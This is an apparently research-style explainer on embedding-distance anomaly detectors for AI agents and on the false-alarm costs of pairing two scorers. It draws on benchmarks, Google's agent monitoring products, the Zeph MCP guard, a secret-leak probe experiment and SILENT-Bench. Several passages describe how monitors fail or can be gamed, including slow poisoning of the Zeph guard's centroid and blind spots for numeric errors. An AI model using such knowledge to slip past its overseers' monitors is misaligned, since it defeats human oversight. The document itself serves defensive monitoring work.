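# Embedding-distance detectors for anomalous language-model agent outputs, and what a second scorer costs in false alarms

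## How an embedding-distance detector works and how its errors are counted

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses each step of a task. The agent reads a request, calls tools such as a search engine, a database or an email account, reads the results and continues until it finishes. Most of its output is routine, but a small share comes from failures, such as obeying an instruction hidden in a web page, getting stuck in a loop or emailing a customer list to a stranger. Operators can write rules against the failures they foresee and use anomaly detection for the rest. Anomaly detection starts from examples of normal behaviour and flags whatever differs from them too much.

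An embedding-distance detector uses an encoder, a model that converts text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts that the encoder treats as similar get nearby embeddings. The detector measures how far a new output's embedding lies from those of a reference set of normal examples, and it flags the output when this distance, the deviation score, exceeds a threshold. The method's main attraction is that it needs no examples of attacks or failures. The drawback is that the score measures unfamiliarity, so the detector can flag the many unfamiliar outputs that are harmless and miss some harmful ones that look ordinary.

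### From an action to a vector

Suppose an agent handles refunds for an online shop and is about to call a payment tool that returns $40 to a customer. The developer of a detector first has to decide what to embed. The tool call alone is short, and the dangerous part may be a single argument, such as the account number, that barely changes the embedding. The agent's message to the customer contains more text but may not mention the account at all. A log of the whole run includes the context, including whether the agent checked the order before paying. But one bad step among forty good ones has little effect on the log's embedding, and the detector can't score the whole run until after the agent has sent the refund.

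Most current encoders produce one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), so the developer has to pool these into a single vector. Averaging them is common, but the developer can also keep only the final token's vector. Xiao and Fan (2026) compared these choices across several encoders in *Text-ADBench*, a benchmark of anomaly detectors for text, and found that the final token did better than averaging in most cases.

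### Four distances

Write x for the embedding of the new output and μ for the centroid, which is the average of all embeddings in the reference set. Cosine distance compares the directions of the two vectors and ignores their lengths:

cosine distance = 1 − (x · μ) / (‖x‖ ‖μ‖)

It runs from 0 for vectors that point the same way, through 1 for vectors at right angles, to 2 for opposite ones.

Some dimensions of an embedding vary a lot among normal texts and others hardly at all. Per-dimension standardised distance corrects for this by dividing each difference by σ, the standard deviation of that dimension in the reference set:

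standardised distance = √[ ((x₁ − μ₁)/σ₁)² + ((x₂ − μ₂)/σ₂)² + … + ((xₙ − μₙ)/σₙ)² ]

Mahalanobis distance goes further and takes account of how the dimensions vary together. With S for the covariance matrix of the reference set, the squared form that most papers on text use is:

Mahalanobis distance = (x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ)

When the dimensions are uncorrelated, this is the square of the standardised distance. When they are correlated, it gives a high score to combinations of values that are rare in the reference set, even if each value is unremarkable on its own. However, the developer has to estimate S, which has more than half a million distinct entries for an encoder with 1,024 dimensions. If there are fewer reference examples than dimensions, S has no inverse unless the developer adjusts it.

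Nearest-neighbour distance does without a centroid:

nearest-neighbour distance = distance from x to the k-th closest embedding in the reference set

Xiao and Fan set k to 3. The formula makes no assumptions about the shape of normal data, but the detector has to store the reference set and search it for every new output.

A two-dimensional example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose the centroid is (5, 5), both dimensions have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is −0.9, so that in normal outputs one number tends to rise when the other falls. Suppose also that normal outputs follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and that each threshold is set so that 95% of them pass.

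| | Cosine distance | Euclidean distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point A, at (7, 3) | 0.072 | 2.83 | 4.2 |
| Point B, at (6, 6) | 0 | 1.41 | 20 |
| Threshold | 0.066 | 2.7 | 6.0 |

Cosine and Euclidean distance both pass B and flag A. So does standardised distance, which matches Euclidean distance here because both standard deviations are 1. Mahalanobis distance passes A and flags B. Normal points lie in a narrow band that slopes down from left to right, and A is inside that band, some way along it. B is closer to the centroid but outside the band, with both its numbers above average. Only about one normal point in 22,000 would have a Mahalanobis distance as large as B's, whereas roughly a third would have a larger Euclidean distance from the centroid.

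All four formulas measure distance from a reference distribution. Some detectors instead measure the distance between two paired texts, such as a prompt before and after cleaning or an instruction and its rewritten version. They usually use cosine distance too, with the second text's embedding in place of μ. This distance can be large even when each text would be normal on its own, and it can be small when both are strange. A paired detector needs no centroid, but its developer still needs normal pairs to learn how much two texts ordinarily differ.

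### Early work on unusual text

Researchers developed these scores for out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising inputs or outputs unlike those in the training or reference data. In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) studied dialogue systems that sort user requests into known intents and should reject everything else. They fine-tuned transformer encoders on the known intents, computed one centroid per intent with a shared covariance matrix, and scored each request by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest centroid. On CLINC150, a dataset with 150 intents, the best encoder reached an AUROC of 0.984 with this score and 0.971 when the score was the classifier's lack of confidence in its top answer. AUROC is the probability that a random anomalous item scores above a random normal one, so 0.5 is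 guessing and 1 is perfect.

One known intent in that study was sending a text message, and the detector wrongly accepted a request to read a friend's text message. Fine-tuning had pulled each intent into a tight cluster, and requests close in meaning to a known intent fell inside its cluster. This kind of error is serious for an agent, because reading a file and deleting it may differ by only one verb.

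Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, extended the method from classification to generated text. They took a model that summarises BBC news articles and averaged its final-layer hidden activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, to get one embedding for the input and another for the output. They then fitted one Gaussian to each kind of embedding, using 10,000 training examples. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.944 on the output embedding and 0.651 on the input embedding. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable the output was under the model's own predictions, reached 0.424, which is worse than chance.

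They also tried subtracting the distance to a second, background Gaussian fitted to broad text, so that the score reflects what is unusual for this task rather than for text in general. This relative Mahalanobis distance raised the output figure to 0.958 and the input figure to 0.828. Neither version worked in every case. On legal texts from outside a translation model's training data, the output scores gave AUROCs of 0.482 and 0.355. The legal texts shared more of their words with the training data than any other test set did, which Ren and colleagues suggest may explain the failure.

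Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022) raised a more general objection in *RAINPROOF*. Mahalanobis distance from a single centroid assumes that normal data form one cloud, and they found that this does not hold for text generation. If half of the shop agent's messages concern refunds and half concern deliveries, the centroid falls between the two groups, where there may be no normal messages. An odd message that lands there gets a score near zero. Podolskiy and colleagues avoided this problem because their data had intent labels, so they could use a centroid for each intent. Generated text has no such obvious classes, although an agent's developer can sometimes use a separate reference set for each task or tool. Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP*, present nearest-neighbour distance as the alternative that avoids Mahalanobis distance's strong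 assumption about the shape of the data.

Darrin and colleagues raised a second problem, which changing the formula does not solve. When they used out-of-distribution detectors to filter a system's inputs, the detectors sometimes removed texts that the system handled well and kept others that it handled badly. Their own method, which uses the model's next-token probabilities instead of embeddings, filtered more in line with the quality of the results. Still, being unfamiliar is different from being wrong, so a high AUROC for detecting unfamiliar text does not guarantee that a detector can find errors.

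### Measuring distance or prompting a language model

Instead of measuring embedding distances, a developer could show a language model some normal examples and ask it to score how suspicious a new text is. Xiao and Fan compared the two approaches on twelve tasks built from ordinary text-classification data. In one task, psychology abstracts are normal and abstracts from other disciplines are anomalies; in another, positive film reviews are normal and negative ones are anomalies. For the distance approach, they used nearest-neighbour scoring and an autoencoder, a small network that learns to compress and rebuild normal embeddings, so that a large rebuilding error marks an anomaly. For the prompting approach, they gave 100 normal texts each to Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B and had each model score every new text between 0 and 1.

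Scoring the embeddings gave average AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.81, against 0.55 and 0.56 for prompting. On the five of the twelve tasks that involve telling one type of encyclopedia entry from another, nearest-neighbour scoring with the Mistral encoder averaged 0.95. On the other seven it averaged 0.68, against 0.59 for prompting the corresponding Mistral model. Prompting did better on the two film-review tasks, where prompted Mistral scored 0.73 and 0.82 and no distance or autoencoder score rose above 0.56. Positive and negative reviews share a subject and most of their vocabulary, so their embeddings overlap, but a language model can read the sentiment directly.

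The comparison is less informative about the language-model judges that companies use in late 2026. Both prompted models are small and now old, and each had only 100 normal texts, compared with 1,000 for the distance methods. On several tasks Llama-3 scored exactly 0.50, which is what a model gets by giving every text the same score. This looks more like a failure to do the task than a limit of prompting. The finding that probably does carry over is that embedding scores are good at detecting changes of subject but weak when the subject stays the same and the meaning is reversed.

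In Xiao and Fan's benchmark, the choice of embedding mattered more than the choice among the better scoring methods. Nearest-neighbour scoring averaged an AUROC of 0.78 across all the embeddings tested and 0.91 with the best embedding for each task. That was the highest average of any method, but with the best embeddings a one-class support vector machine reached 0.90 and an autoencoder 0.89. No embedding was best on every task, and an operator without labelled anomalies has no sure way to pick the right one in advance, so 0.91 is closer to an upper limit than to the performance to expect.

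### Setting the threshold

To interpret a distance such as 0.31, the operator needs to know how normal outputs score. The standard way to set a threshold is to score normal outputs that are not in the reference set and take a high quantile of their scores. With 1,000 held-out outputs and a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is the 950th score in ascending order. The outputs have to be held out because a reference example is artificially close to a set that contains it. In nearest-neighbour scoring, it is its own nearest neighbour, at a distance of zero.

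The operator chooses a target false-positive rate, the share of normal outputs that the detector flags. Setting the threshold to meet it requires only normal outputs, so it can be done when no anomalies are available. Darrin and colleagues chose their threshold so that at least 80% of normal data would pass, accepting a false-positive rate of up to 20%. Much stricter targets need much more data. With 1,000 held-out outputs, a target of one false alarm in a thousand depends on a single extreme score. Even at a 5% target, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 outputs and more than two with 100. When the agent gets a new tool or underlying model, its normal outputs shift, and the old threshold no longer gives the chosen rate.

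### Counting the errors

Recall is the share of anomalous outputs that the detector flags. Measuring it does require anomalies, usually ones that researchers construct. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that really are anomalous, and it is the figure that the person reading the alerts experiences. It depends on recall, on the false-positive rate and on the base rate, the share of all outputs that are anomalous before any detector runs:

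precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

Take 10,000 agent actions of which 100 are anomalous, and a detector with a recall of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 5%. It flags 80 of the 100 anomalies. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 normal actions, which is 495. Of 575 alerts, 80 are real, so precision is about 14%, and someone who works through the list will find six false alarms for every true one. Other values give very different results at the same recall:

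| Anomalies in 10,000 actions | False-positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 100 | 5% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 100 | 1% | 80 | 99 | 45% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 80 | 10 | 89% |
| 10 | 5% | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |

An operator cannot move down the middle rows by raising the threshold alone, because that also lowers recall. Moving down them requires a better score, or possibly a second scorer alongside the first.

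AUROC summarises performance over all possible thresholds and does not change with the base rate, so it is useful for comparing methods but a poor guide to how many alerts people will have to review. The detector of Podolskiy and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.984, but it flagged 6.8% of normal requests at the threshold where it caught 95% of the foreign ones. If one request in a hundred were foreign, 10,000 requests would produce 95 true alerts and 673 false ones, a precision of 12%. Precision tends to be higher on test sets because they contain so many anomalies. In the Text-ADBench tasks, between 12% and 63% of the test texts are anomalous, and at the upper end a detector that flagged texts at random would have a precision of 63%.

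A false-positive rate means little without its unit, because per-action and per-run rates are not comparable. A 5% rate per action is a much higher rate per run. If a run has 20 actions and the errors are independent, 64% of normal runs will contain at least one alert. Errors within a run are probably not independent, since an unusual but legitimate task tends to produce several unusual actions, so the true figure may well be lower.

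### Blocking or observing

The harm a false alarm does depends on how the detector responds to a flagged action. In the example above, blocking every flagged action would stop 495 legitimate actions to prevent 80 bad ones. If the detector only raises alerts, it interrupts nobody, but the email has already been sent or the file is already gone by the time anyone reads the alert.

The open-source agent project Zeph (2026) takes the second approach in zeph-mcp, its component for tools that connect through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to outside services. The guard scores what the tools return, not what the agent writes. It keeps a separate centroid for each server and flags a tool's output when its cosine distance from that centroid exceeds a fixed threshold. The agent receives the output immediately, while the guard embeds and compares it in the background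 and uses the result to update a trust score for the server. If the encoder fails, the output goes through unscored. Until a server has supplied a minimum number of clean outputs, the guard instead looks for text patterns typical of prompt injection, which is the planting of instructions in material the agent will read. A comment in the code describes the embedding check as a way to notice drift in established servers, not as a first line of defence.

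An attacker can slowly poison a centroid that updates itself by feeding the guard outputs that each differ a little from the last. Once the centroid has settled, Zeph limits each new clean output to a 1% weight in the average. One of the project's tests feeds in 50 vectors at right angles to the original centroid and confirms that the centroid keeps about 60% of its original component. This limit slows poisoning but does not prevent it. By the same arithmetic, and with the threshold of 0.35 that most of the tests use, such a vector would pass as normal after 62 of them had entered the average. An attacker would first have to get them recorded as clean, but according to a note in the code, whoever controls a server's earliest outputs can still shape the centroid from the start. The tests check this arithmetic on toy vectors and do not measure recall or false-positive rate on real tool outputs,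 so the guard's accuracy is still unknown.

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, in private preview in late 2026, also observes without blocking. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, it reads an agent's logs and execution traces separately from the live system, so it does not slow the agent down. Statistical and lightweight machine-learning models flag unusual sessions, though the overview does not mention embeddings. Another stage analyzes the flagged sessions and writes an explanation, and a third examines individual tool calls. Each finding has a score from 0 to 1, which Google Cloud's reference for programmers describes as confidence that the session contains a true anomaly. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*, gives the example of an inventory agent that repeatedly fetches 100 items at a time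 until the user has the entire catalogue. No call fails or clearly breaks a policy, but the pattern is unusual enough to review.

Google has published one accuracy result for the service, from a test on simulated reviews of legal documents. The test covered a detector for token misuse, meaning sessions that run up charges by generating text nobody needs. *Google previews a tool to catch AI assistants running up your bills* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that adding this detector raised the share of deliberately wasteful sessions the service caught from 29% to 76%, with no additional false alarms on demanding but legitimate work. This is a large gain in recall on a narrow kind of misuse, but precision can't be calculated from a change in false alarms without their rate. The checks run about two minutes behind the conversation, so they can limit a bill but can't stop an email from being sent.

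For irreversible actions, Google offers a separate product that does block. *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a language-model judge that compares each proposed tool call with the user's request and with rules the company has written in plain language. If the call fails either comparison, the system replaces it with a denial message. The judge's verdicts can vary, and Google advises customers to begin with a dry run and review the verdicts before enforcing them. During the dry run, an operator can count false alarms on real traffic while they take up only reading time.

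## What two scorers can and cannot gain over one

A dual scorer applies two scorers to the same output and combines their scores into one decision. The pair might be distances from two encoders, a distance and a written rule, or a distance and a language-model judge. Under the OR rule, the detector flags an output if either scorer does, and under the AND rule, only if both do. OR catches more anomalies than either scorer alone but raises more false alarms, while AND catches fewer anomalies and raises fewer false alarms. How much these numbers change depends on how often the two scorers make the same mistakes, which can't be calculated from their separate error rates.

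### Flagging on either scorer or on both

The simplest assumption is that the scorers err independently within each class. Among anomalous outputs, a miss by scorer A then makes a miss by scorer B neither more nor less likely, and the same holds for false alarms among normal outputs. Write r for recall and f for the false-positive rate. OR misses an anomaly only if both scorers miss it, and lets a normal output through only if both do:

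OR recall = 1 − (1 − r_A)(1 − r_B)

OR false-positive rate = 1 − (1 − f_A)(1 − f_B)

AND needs both scorers to fire, so the rates multiply:

AND recall = r_A × r_B

AND false-positive rate = f_A × f_B

This example uses the same 10,000 actions as before, 100 of them anomalous. Scorer A is the earlier detector, with a recall of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 5%. Scorer B has the same false-positive rate but a recall of 0.60.

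| | Recall | False-positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.80 | 5% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| B alone | 0.60 | 5% | 60 | 495 | 11% |
| OR | 0.92 | 9.75% | 92 | 965 | 9% |
| AND | 0.48 | 0.25% | 48 | 25 | 66% |

Adding B under the OR rule finds 12 more anomalies but raises 470 more false alarms, about 39 for each extra anomaly. Under AND, the reviewer reads 73 alerts instead of 575, but 52 anomalies go undetected instead of 20.

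Medical researchers use the same arithmetic to combine diagnostic tests. In *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025) favour AND when the base rate is low, because most errors are then false positives, and OR when it is high. Agent failures are usually rare, which suggests using AND. But this assumes that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and an operator who would rather read a thousand false alarms than miss one leaked customer list could still prefer OR.

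### When both scorers make the same mistakes

If A and B each still flag 5% of normal actions, but 3% of normal actions set off both, the AND rule's false-positive rate is 3% instead of 0.25%. With recall still at 0.48, it produces 48 true alerts and 297 false ones, so precision falls to about 14%. A alone had the same precision and caught 80 anomalies. The OR rule does slightly better than before because it counts a shared false alarm only once. Its false-positive rate is 5% + 5% − 3% = 7%.

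False alarms shared by both scorers therefore raise the AND rule's false-positive rate, and shared misses lower the OR rule's recall. If the operator knows only each scorer's separate rates, the range of possible combined results is wide. Under Böttcher and colleagues' bounds for dependent tests, the AND rule in this example could have a recall from 0.40 to 0.60 and a false-positive rate from 0 to 5%, so its precision could be between 7% and 100%.

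One extra number for each class, a covariance, removes the uncertainty. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease in sheep, adds a covariance to each product, so AND recall becomes r_A × r_B plus the covariance of the two scorers' detections among true cases. The false-positive rate gets a separate covariance, taken among healthy animals. For an agent, the operator can measure the false-positive covariance by running both scorers on held-out normal outputs and counting how many both flag. Measuring the recall covariance requires anomalies, and the result from one class can't be used for the other.

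Böttcher and colleagues checked nine COVID-19 antibody tests for independence among both infected and uninfected people. Among infected people, two tests were both positive 1.42 times as often as independence predicts, on average across the 36 pairs. If two scorers with a recall of 0.60 overlapped that much, OR would catch 69% of anomalies instead of 84%. Among uninfected people, two tests were both negative 0.99 times as often as predicted, but this is weak evidence of independence because the ratio stays close to 1 whenever false positives are rare. In the example above it would be 1.03, even though joint false alarms are twelve times as common as independence predicts. How often both scorers flag the same normal output is a better measure of this overlap.

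*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) states that, for monitors of language models, OR helps when the monitors' misses differ and AND helps when their false alarms differ. It tested this on a grammar task with two monitors, one that reads features of the model's hidden activations and a hand-written sentence parser. Requiring both to fire removed every false alarm without reducing recall. However, the parser had no false alarms, so AND could not have had any either, whether or not the two monitors' errors were correlated.

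Two encoders are unlikely to err independently. Developers train large models on overlapping collections of web text, and *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) gives this overlap as a reason to expect similar internal representations. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) describes the stronger hypothesis that the similarity between two texts should depend little on which encoder computes it. If so, mostly the same outputs will look unusual under both encoders.

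*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence for this. It used three different encoders to measure how far apart 703 pairs of language models were in their responses. The encoders ranked the pairs similarly, with rank correlations between 0.85 and 0.92. Each distance summarises many responses, so scores for single outputs probably agree less.

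Encoders also share weaknesses. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested 13 encoders on numerical details in text and found an average accuracy of 0.54, where guessing gives 0.50. If the shop's agent refunds $4,000 instead of $40, both encoders may place the message among the normal refunds, in which case no combination of their scores would flag the error. A rule that limits refunds to $500 would catch it.

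Replacing the encoders with language-model judges doesn't necessarily help. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a finding by Kohli that a panel of nine leading models provides only about as much independent information as two votes. Veterinary and medical statisticians look for tests that work differently. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* considers it reasonable to assume independence only when the tests are based on different biology, such as inspecting tissue and detecting DNA. For an agent, the closest equivalent might be to score its message by embedding distance and check the arguments of its tool call with a rule. MOOD also combines two different kinds of evidence by adding a novelty detector to a guard model, which is a classifier trained on labelled examples to judge whether a conversation is safe.

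### Comparing one scorer with two at the same false-positive rate

The OR pair has higher recall than A (0.92 versus 0.80), but it also has a higher false-positive rate (9.75% versus 5%). Lowering A's threshold would also raise its recall, so a fair test gives the single scorer and the pair the same total false-positive rate. If the two scorers' false positives are independent, each scorer in an OR pair needs a false-positive rate of about 2.5% to keep the total within 5%. Each scorer in an AND pair can have a rate of 22%, because 0.22 × 0.22 is about 5%.

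How much recall each change costs or adds depends on the distribution of the scores. As an illustration, suppose that each scorer's results follow a Gaussian distribution for normal outputs and another of the same width, shifted upwards, for anomalous ones. A recall of 0.80 at a 5% false-positive rate then corresponds to a shift of 2.49 standard deviations, and a recall of 0.60 to a shift of 1.90. With independent errors, the results are:

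| Detector, at a total false-positive rate of 5% | False-positive rate of each scorer | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 5% | 0.80 |
| OR pair | 2.5% | 0.84 |
| AND pair | 22% | 0.84 |
| Sum of the two scores | no separate thresholds | 0.93 |

The OR pair's advantage shrinks from twelve percentage points to four. At the pair's original false-positive rate of 9.75%, A alone would catch 88% of anomalies, so about two-thirds of the apparent gain came from accepting more false alarms. The AND pair with shared errors caught 48% of anomalies at a false-positive rate of 3%, while A alone would catch 73% with its threshold raised to give the same rate.

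An operator who doesn't know how the errors overlap can set each scorer in an OR pair to a 2.5% false-alarm rate. The combined rate then can't exceed 5%, however much the errors overlap, but it may be well below that and leave some of the allowance unused. A better method is to apply the complete rule to held-out normal outputs and adjust the thresholds until the pair meets the target. *VSCOUT* (2026), an outlier detector for high-dimensional monitoring data, includes a check of this kind. It flags an observation when at least two of four indicators fire. Two of those indicators, a distance and a reconstruction error, tend to rise together, so the method supplements the formula for its overall false-alarm rate with a test on normal data.

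### Adding the scores

In the Gaussian example, the sum of the two scores does much better than either the OR rule or the AND rule because it keeps information that the separate thresholds discard. An output that scores just below both thresholds passes under both rules, but its total may be very unusual.

Before adding the scores, the operator has to put them on a common scale, since a cosine distance of 0.31 and a judge's rating of 0.31 aren't comparable. One way is to subtract each scorer's average on normal outputs and divide by its standard deviation. The operator can then choose a single threshold for the sum from held-out normal outputs, as with one scorer. If the scorers share false alarms, the threshold is higher, but the false-positive rate still meets the target.

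Correlation between the scores still lowers recall. If the two scores in the example have a correlation of 0.8 within each class, the recall of the sum drops from 0.93 to 0.75, which is worse than A alone. With equal weights, a second scorer as weak as B stops helping once the correlation exceeds about 0.55. Giving A more weight avoids the loss, but at a correlation of 0.8 the best weights give B almost no influence, and recall is 0.80. The operator would also need labelled anomalies to find those weights. Adding more scorers doesn't remove an error that they all share. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* cites a result by Afrin and Shihab that such an error survives averaging and can't be seen in the scores.

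Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, compared several ways of combining signals in simulated security logs. The experiment concerns security alerts, not agent text, and its signals come from correlation rules and from baselines of normal behaviour for people, devices and services. Besides adding the signals up, Canale tried these combinations:

- The maximum uses only the strongest signal.
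- Noisy-OR keeps a running risk r for each person or device and updates it to 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w) when a signal of weight w arrives. Two signals of weight 0.5 therefore give a risk of 0.75, where a sum would give 1.
- Independent-detector counting accepts corroboration only from separate detectors, so two rules belonging to the same detector don't confirm each other.

| | Recall | False alarms per day | Recall within 10 false alarms per day |
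|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.61 | 399 | 0.02 |
| Noisy-OR | 0.62 | 290 | 0.10 |
| Independent-detector counting | 0.58 | 78 | 0.18 |
| Maximum | 0.16 | 0.9 | 0.16 |

These figures are averages over ten simulated runs, and recall is the share of injected attacks that lead to at least one alert. When each method is limited to ten false alarms a day, the maximum finds eight times as many attacks as the sum, although the maximum has by far the lowest recall and the sum has among the highest when false alarms are ignored. Counting only separate detectors removed almost three-quarters of noisy-OR's false alarms and lowered its recall by four points, as one would expect if signals from the same detector are often wrong at the same time.

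The sum's poor performance is consistent with the Gaussian example, which added only two independent scores of similar quality. Canale's sum adds many signals of very uneven quality, so a busy but harmless account can probably collect enough weak ones to trigger an alert. Among the hand-set methods, discounting signals from rules that fire often gave the largest improvement. With that change, noisy-OR kept its recall of 0.62 with 30 false alarms a day, and reached a recall of 0.49 within the limit of ten. On held-out runs, a combination trained on labelled attacks had a recall of 0.59 within the limit, compared with 0.45 for the discounted noisy-OR.

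### Cascades

A cascade runs the second scorer only on some outputs. In the simplest cascade, scorer B checks whatever scorer A has flagged, and the detector raises an alert if B agrees. This is the AND rule in sequence. Böttcher and colleagues show that it has the same recall and false-positive rate as running both tests on every case, but needs fewer second tests. In the example, B would score 575 actions instead of 10,000, which saves a lot of computation if B is a large language model.

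A cascade with two thresholds can also change the decisions. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes one for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The first scorer is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's hidden activations and takes little compute. The cascade allows requests that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and leaves the rest for a prompted language model to decide. Widening the band between the thresholds sends more requests to the language model, which increases the compute used.

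In the Gaussian example, suppose that 1% of normal actions score above A's upper threshold and another 14% fall in the middle band. About 56% of anomalies would then score above the upper threshold and 36% would fall in the band. If B decides the middle cases with its usual error rates, the cascade's recall is 0.56 + 0.36 × 0.60 = 0.78, and its false-positive rate is 1% + 14% × 5% = 1.7%. A alone would have a recall of 0.64 at the same false-positive rate. Precision rises to about 32%, and B scores only about 1,400 of the 10,000 actions.

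The remaining 7% of anomalies fall below the lower threshold, so B never scores them. The calculation also assumes that B does as well in the middle band as elsewhere, although these are the cases that were hard for A. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes a similar problem in medicine, where the second of two positively dependent tests is less sensitive among people whom the first test missed. The Sentinel Agents study measured OR, AND and cascade rules on agent messages, so its results do not depend on this assumption.

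### False alarms over a whole episode

If any alarm stops the agent, the operator needs the false-positive rate per run, not per action. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the false-alarm risk as the chance that a monitor fires at least once during a safe sequence. With n independent steps and a false-positive rate of f at each, this chance is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) reports that a 5% rate per step gives a 23% chance over five steps and 40% over ten.

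Over a run of 20 normal actions, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87% for the OR pair, which has a 9.75% false-alarm rate per action, and 5% for the independent AND pair, which has a 0.25% rate. If the AND pair's scorers share false alarms on 3% of normal actions, the chance rises to 46%. These figures assume that errors are independent from one action to the next. Gao shows that without this assumption, a 5% rate per step is compatible with any rate from 5% to 100% over 20 steps, so the operator has to measure the false-alarm rate over whole episodes.

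Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, did this for agents under pressure to leak a secret. The agent ran on the open-weight model Qwen3-32B and held a secret, such as a deploy token, that its operator had told it never to share. A second agent repeatedly asked for the secret, for up to 20 rounds. Before the model generated any text in each call, a probe read its hidden activations and estimated whether the call would leak the secret. Raghav trained the probe on labelled leaks, so it is not a distance detector.

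Raghav set the threshold so that 5% of calls in harmless control episodes would exceed it. On test episodes, the probe caught 31 of 38 leaking calls, or 82%. Of all the calls it flagged, 24% were real leaks. It also flagged 5.5% of calls in refusing episodes, where the agent never gave in. These episodes had a median of 23 scored calls. If errors had been independent at 5% per call, about 69% of refusing episodes would have had at least one false alarm, but only 59% did, because false alarms clustered in the same episodes. Stopping the agent at the first alarm would still have ended more than half of the episodes in which it kept the secret.

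Raghav then raised the threshold until only about 5% of refusing episodes contained an alarm. At this stricter threshold, the probe caught 10 of the 38 leaking episodes by the first leak, compared with 33 at the original threshold. Raghav chose the stricter threshold using the test episodes to show the trade-off. A threshold set on the training episodes did not transfer to the test episodes, where it flagged 29% of the refusing ones.

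Setting a threshold per episode also takes more data than setting one per call, because 23 calls from one episode count as a single example. Gao calculates that certifying a 5% false-alarm limit with 95% confidence takes at least 59 independent normal episodes. The same formula gives about 300 for a 1% limit. Raghav's test set had 51 refusing episodes.

The AND rule, which stops an episode only when both scorers flag the same call, lowers the false-positive rate at every call. Raghav tested it by pairing the probe with each of two text checks on the same input. One was Jev, a commercial model that estimates the probability of a leak without training on the task. The other was a simple word-frequency classifier trained on the same labelled calls as the probe. All detectors had to meet the same limit on stopping episodes in which the agent refused.

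| | Leaking episodes caught, at most 5% of refusing episodes stopped | Leaking episodes caught, at most 10% stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 10 of 38 | 17 of 38 |
| Best pairing with the word-frequency classifier | 9 of 38 | 15 of 38 |
| Best pairing with Jev | 5 of 38 | 11 of 38 |

With so few episodes, the 95% interval for the probe alone at the 5% limit runs from 3% to 58%. That is too uncertain to show that pairing makes detection worse, but there is no sign that it helps. This is despite Raghav choosing all the thresholds on the test episodes, which gave pairings an advantage because they have more thresholds to tune.

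At such strict settings each text check missed most leaks, so requiring agreement discarded leaks that the probe had caught. The word-frequency classifier still scored individual calls well overall, with an AUROC of 0.96 against 0.98 for the probe. But it was trained on the same labels and used the same input as the probe, and Raghav recommends sending flagged calls to a reviewer with different information, such as a person or a check on the drafted reply. The secrets in this experiment were exact strings, so a filter that searched each outgoing message for them would have caught the leaks without any trained scorer.

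## SILENT-Bench: scoring agent runs by distance from successful ones

Raghav trained the leak probe on labelled leaks, but an operator who has no labelled failures can collect successful runs and measure how far each new run is from them. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tried this on customer-service agents in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*. They measured distance in two ways, using the model's hidden activations and an embedding of the agent's text, and compared both with much simpler measures, such as the length of the run.

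SILENT-Bench targets silent failures, in which an agent stops before the task is done, raises no error and answers fluently. In one run, a customer needed to change a flight reservation. The agent looked up the customer's details and then transferred the customer to a human colleague without changing anything. The log contains no error message and reads like a polite hand-off.

### How τ-bench labels a run

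SILENT-Bench, Naagarajan and Streif's corpus, consists of agent runs on τ-bench, a benchmark with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In each task, a language model plays the customer, following written instructions (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, *τ-bench*, 2024). The agent talks to this simulated customer, follows a policy document, and uses tools that read and change a database. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the only correct final state and searches the agent's replies for any information the task requires, such as the amount of a refund. The run counts as a success only if it passes both checks.

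The label doesn't depend on how the conversation sounds, so a fluent failure still counts as a failure. But a successful run isn't always a good one. Yao and colleagues note that an agent can pass after issuing a return without the customer's confirmation, which violates the policy. Some tasks also require no change to the database, such as those where the agent should refuse the request. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks.

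This matters for a detector that defines normal behaviour from successful runs. In the main test, the agent ran on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from 2024. It succeeded in 46 of 200 airline runs (23%) and 18 of 460 retail runs (4%), which is worse than an agent that does nothing. Some successes in the reference set may therefore be runs where the agent gave up on a task that happened to need no action. Such runs would look much like the failures the detector is meant to find.

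### Two distances from the successful runs

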